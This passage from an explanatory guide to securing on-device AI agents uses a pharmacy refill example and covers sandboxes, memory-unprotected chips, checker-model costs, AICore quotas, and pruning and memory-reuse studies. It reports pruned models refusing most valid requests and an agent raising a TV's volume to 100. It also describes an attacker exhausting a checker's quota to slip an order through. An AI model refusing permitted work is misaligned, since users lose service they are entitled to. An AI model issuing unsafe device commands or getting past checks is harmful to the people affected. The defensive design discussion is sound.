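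Android also has a ready-made sandbox for small programs written in JavaScript or WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a compact code format whose programs can use only their own block of memory and the functions the surrounding app supplies. Google's *JavaScriptSandbox* describes an isolated process, exclusive to the app, where this code can't see the app's data unless the app passes it in. A developer can give each task its own process or have several tasks share one. Sharing a process makes tasks start faster and use less memory, but it separates them less well. The available features depend on the phone's version of WebView, so the app has to check for a feature before using it.

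The pharmacy could also show the agent's chat in a web view. A web page can't call the app's functions unless the developer connects them, so the developer could expose only the four tools. But the JavaScript sandbox uses fewer resources, doesn't need a web view and can also run in a background service, according to Google's *Executing JavaScript and WebAssembly*.

On iOS, the counterpart is a helper extension, which Apple's *Creating enhanced security helper extensions* recommends for handling data from untrusted sources. It runs in its own process under tighter restrictions than the app and can't display anything, so it has to ask the app to do that. This approach may not work on older phones. One developer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that an app with the related Enhanced Security capability would not install on a device running iOS 18.

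The pharmacy could use an isolated process to read sellers' descriptions and photographed prescriptions. An attacker who took over that process would find no login and no network access. But the process still has to return a result, such as a prescription number, and isolation doesn't make the result correct, so the server has to check it like any other value from the agent.

IronClaw, one of the four personal agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox that limits their access to files and lets them contact only approved web addresses. But tools it reaches through an MCP server run outside this sandbox.

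### Chips without memory protection

Suppose the pharmacy also sells a dispenser that releases tablets when the agent tells it to. Many such devices run on a microcontroller, a small, cheap chip that contains a processor and memory. Some microcontrollers lack memory protection, the hardware feature that phones and computers use to stop one program from reading or changing another's memory.

Without memory protection, all the code on the chip shares the same memory. The dispenser might store its limit, one tablet every 24 hours, as a number in that memory. A bug in the code that receives network messages could let an attacker change the number to 20, and the chip would not block the change. A mediation layer on the same chip would be just as exposed. Other microcontrollers can protect a few regions of memory, but only if the device's developer sets this up.

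A safer dispenser enforces the limit where the network code can't change it. A second chip with no network connection could control the motor and accept only the command "release one tablet", at most once a day. The mechanism could also hold just one tablet at a time. A useful language model would not fit on a chip like this, so the agent would run on a phone or server, and the dispenser should treat the agent's commands as untrusted.

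### Memory and waiting time

The costs of running and checking an agent depend on the hardware, so the following figures are assumptions for illustration. Suppose the pharmacy wants to run the model on the phone to keep medical details private. A model with 3 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, needs this much memory for its parameters, or weights:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \times 4\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 1.5 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes} = 1.5\ \text{GB}$$

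The size is realistic, since Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, according to *What's New in Apple's Foundation Models Framework at WWDC 2026* (2026). On a phone with 8 GB of memory, the 1.5 GB of weights would take up almost a fifth, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. A separate checking model of the same size would double the memory used for weights. The pharmacy could avoid this by using the same model for both jobs, but then text that deceives the agent might also get past the check.

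Checking also takes time. Suppose a customer's request takes 12 steps, of which only two have consequences: saving the draft and submitting the order.

| Check | Number of checks | Time per check | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks every step | 12 | 0.8 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| A second model checks the two consequential steps | 2 | 0.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Written rules check every step | 12 | 0.002 seconds | 0.024 seconds |

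The fastest sensible combination is to run the rules at every step and the second model at two steps, which adds about 1.6 seconds. The app's code, not the agent, should specify which steps are consequential.

One order uses little of the battery. If the model draws 5 watts while it runs, 9.6 seconds of checking uses 48 joules, or about 0.09% of a 15 watt-hour battery. The customer would notice the wait long before the battery drain. An agent that works all day would use more, and Android limits how much one app may use the phone's shared model.

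### Quotas, background work and lost connections

Android can supply the model itself. Its AICore service runs Gemini Nano, a small Google model that several apps share, so the pharmacy doesn't have to include 1.5 GB of weights in its app. The sharing comes with restrictions, which Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* sets out:

- An app that sends too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error.
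- An app can also exceed a longer-term battery quota, for example a daily one, and gets a different error.
- The model answers only the app that the user has open in front. Any request from the background fails.

The last rule means the pharmacy can't have the on-device model prepare Nadia's refill overnight. In a conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), a Google speaker described background requests as waiting in a queue behind those from the app in use. The speaker may have been describing AICore itself rather than the interface ordinary developers get. Either way, a monthly refill doesn't need a model, because the server can prepare it with ordinary code and send Nadia a notification.

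The errors matter most when the checking model fails. If the app treats a missing answer as approval, an attacker could exhaust the quota and then send the bad order. The app should instead stop and let Nadia order by hand.

Without an internet connection, an agent using an on-device model can still prepare a request, but it can't complete one because the server enforces the limits. If the connection fails just after Nadia confirms, the app can't determine whether the server received the order, so it will send the order again. Each draft has its own number, so the server can detect the duplicate and dispense only one pack. Drafts should also expire, or a phone that reconnects after a week could submit an order that Nadia has since placed by telephone.

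### Updates that the developer doesn't control

According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps Gemini Nano up to date, so the model can change even when the pharmacy has not changed its app. Different phones also run different versions, such as nano-v2 on the Pixel 9 and nano-v3 on the Pixel 10. An agent that passed the pharmacy's tests on one phone may choose the wrong prescription more often on the other.

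An app can check which version of the model a phone has. The pharmacy could record the version with each order and turn the agent off on versions it hasn't tested. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, Android may keep both the old and the new model for up to three days during an update, which takes up extra storage.

The pharmacy's own fixes can also be slow to reach customers who rarely update their apps, which is another reason to put the limits on the server. A smart-home device may never receive an update, so its basic limits have to be right when it leaves the factory.

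### What a smaller model forgets

Developers can save memory by pruning a model, which means removing the parts that seem to contribute least. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa group, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how pruning affects a model's handling of smart-home commands. They pruned four of Alibaba's Qwen models by various methods, retrained each one on smart-home tasks, and tested it on more than 19,500 requests.

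Three of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every word. Pruning these models by 10% lowered accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of the eight combinations of model and method, but heavier pruning lowered it sharply.

The fourth was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each word. The team removed 70% of the experts, which cut the model from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion. Accuracy changed by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. At 4 bits per parameter, it would still need about 6.25 GB, so it would suit a home hub better than most phones.

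The dense models lost some abilities faster than others. Zhang and colleagues divided each command into an operation, a device, a setting and a value. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", these are "set", the bedroom light, brightness and 50. After 50% pruning, accuracy had fallen on average as follows:

| Part of the command | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Operation | 21.1 |
| Device | 24.2 |
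| Setting | 14.5 |
| Value | 20.7 |

The pruned models were somewhat better at choosing the right kind of action than the right device or number. In the pharmacy, a similar loss would produce an agent that correctly decides to draft a refill but picks the wrong prescription, which is the kind of mistake the server's limits are least likely to catch.

Heavy pruning also made the smallest dense model refuse more requests that it could have carried out. The unpruned model refused 7.7% of these valid requests. Removing half of the model raised that share to 56.2% with one pruning method and 80.8% with another. The model pruned with the second method also declined 99.9% of the impossible requests, so a developer who tested only those would have judged it almost perfect. Any test of an agent's restraint therefore needs valid requests as well.

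Individual answers can also change while the average score stays the same. On one of the three task sets, the mixture-of-experts model switched between right and wrong answers at some point on 14.1% of requests as the team removed more experts, up to 90% of them. A developer should therefore repeat the safety tests after each round of pruning, even if the overall score doesn't change. The study covered only Qwen models and didn't measure how much faster the pruned versions ran.

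### Reusing earlier commands

An agent can also save time by remembering how it carried out earlier requests. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, an agent that does this on Samsung's SmartThings platform. It divides a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into smaller tasks, like adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp. It stores each task with the commands that carry it out, leaving blanks for values such as the temperature. When a similar request arrives, IoTGPT reuses the stored commands and skips some of its calls to the language model.

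The team tested IoTGPT on 97 tasks in a simulated home with 26 devices. They first ran the tasks with an empty memory, then reworded them and ran them again with a full one. With GPT-4o as the model, the full memory cut the average waiting time by 34.44% and the cost by 25.33%, and the agent completed more tasks correctly. This test favours the memory because every request in the second round had a counterpart in the first, while a real household would also make new requests.

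The memory doesn't establish that a command is safe. In the team's user study, one participant complained that "the system" had suddenly raised the television's volume to 100. Yu and colleagues report this remark while discussing agents that rely heavily on the model, mainly an older agent called SAGE. But they also use the example to describe a limitation of their own prototype, which relies on the user to spot unsafe commands. IoTGPT first tests new commands in a simulated home, but it looks for technical errors there, and a volume of 100 may be a valid setting.

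When IoTGPT recalls a stored task, it checks that the devices are still available and looks for preferences that suit the situation, but it doesn't check whether the action is still appropriate. It finds earlier tasks by comparing their meaning with that of the new request, so a request that is similar but not the same could retrieve the wrong commands.

A pharmacy agent with such a memory might store Nadia's order in March and reuse it in June:

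| Stored in March | The situation in June | What a fresh check does |
|---|---|---|
| The prescription for 5 mg tablets | The doctor has cancelled it and prescribed 10 mg | The server refuses the draft |
| One pack | She collected a pack at the counter last week | The server refuses the draft as too early |
| A price of 6 euros | The price is now 45 euros | The app sends her to the ordinary checkout |
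| Her home address | She has moved but not updated it | Only the confirmation screen can reveal the mistake |

Her approval in March covered only that order, so the app has to ask her again. The agent can safely reuse the steps for preparing an order, as long as the server checks the current values each time. A stored command to unlock the front door needs a fresh check for the same reason. These checks add very little time, because reuse is faster mainly by skipping the model, and a rule takes only about 2 milliseconds under the earlier assumption.
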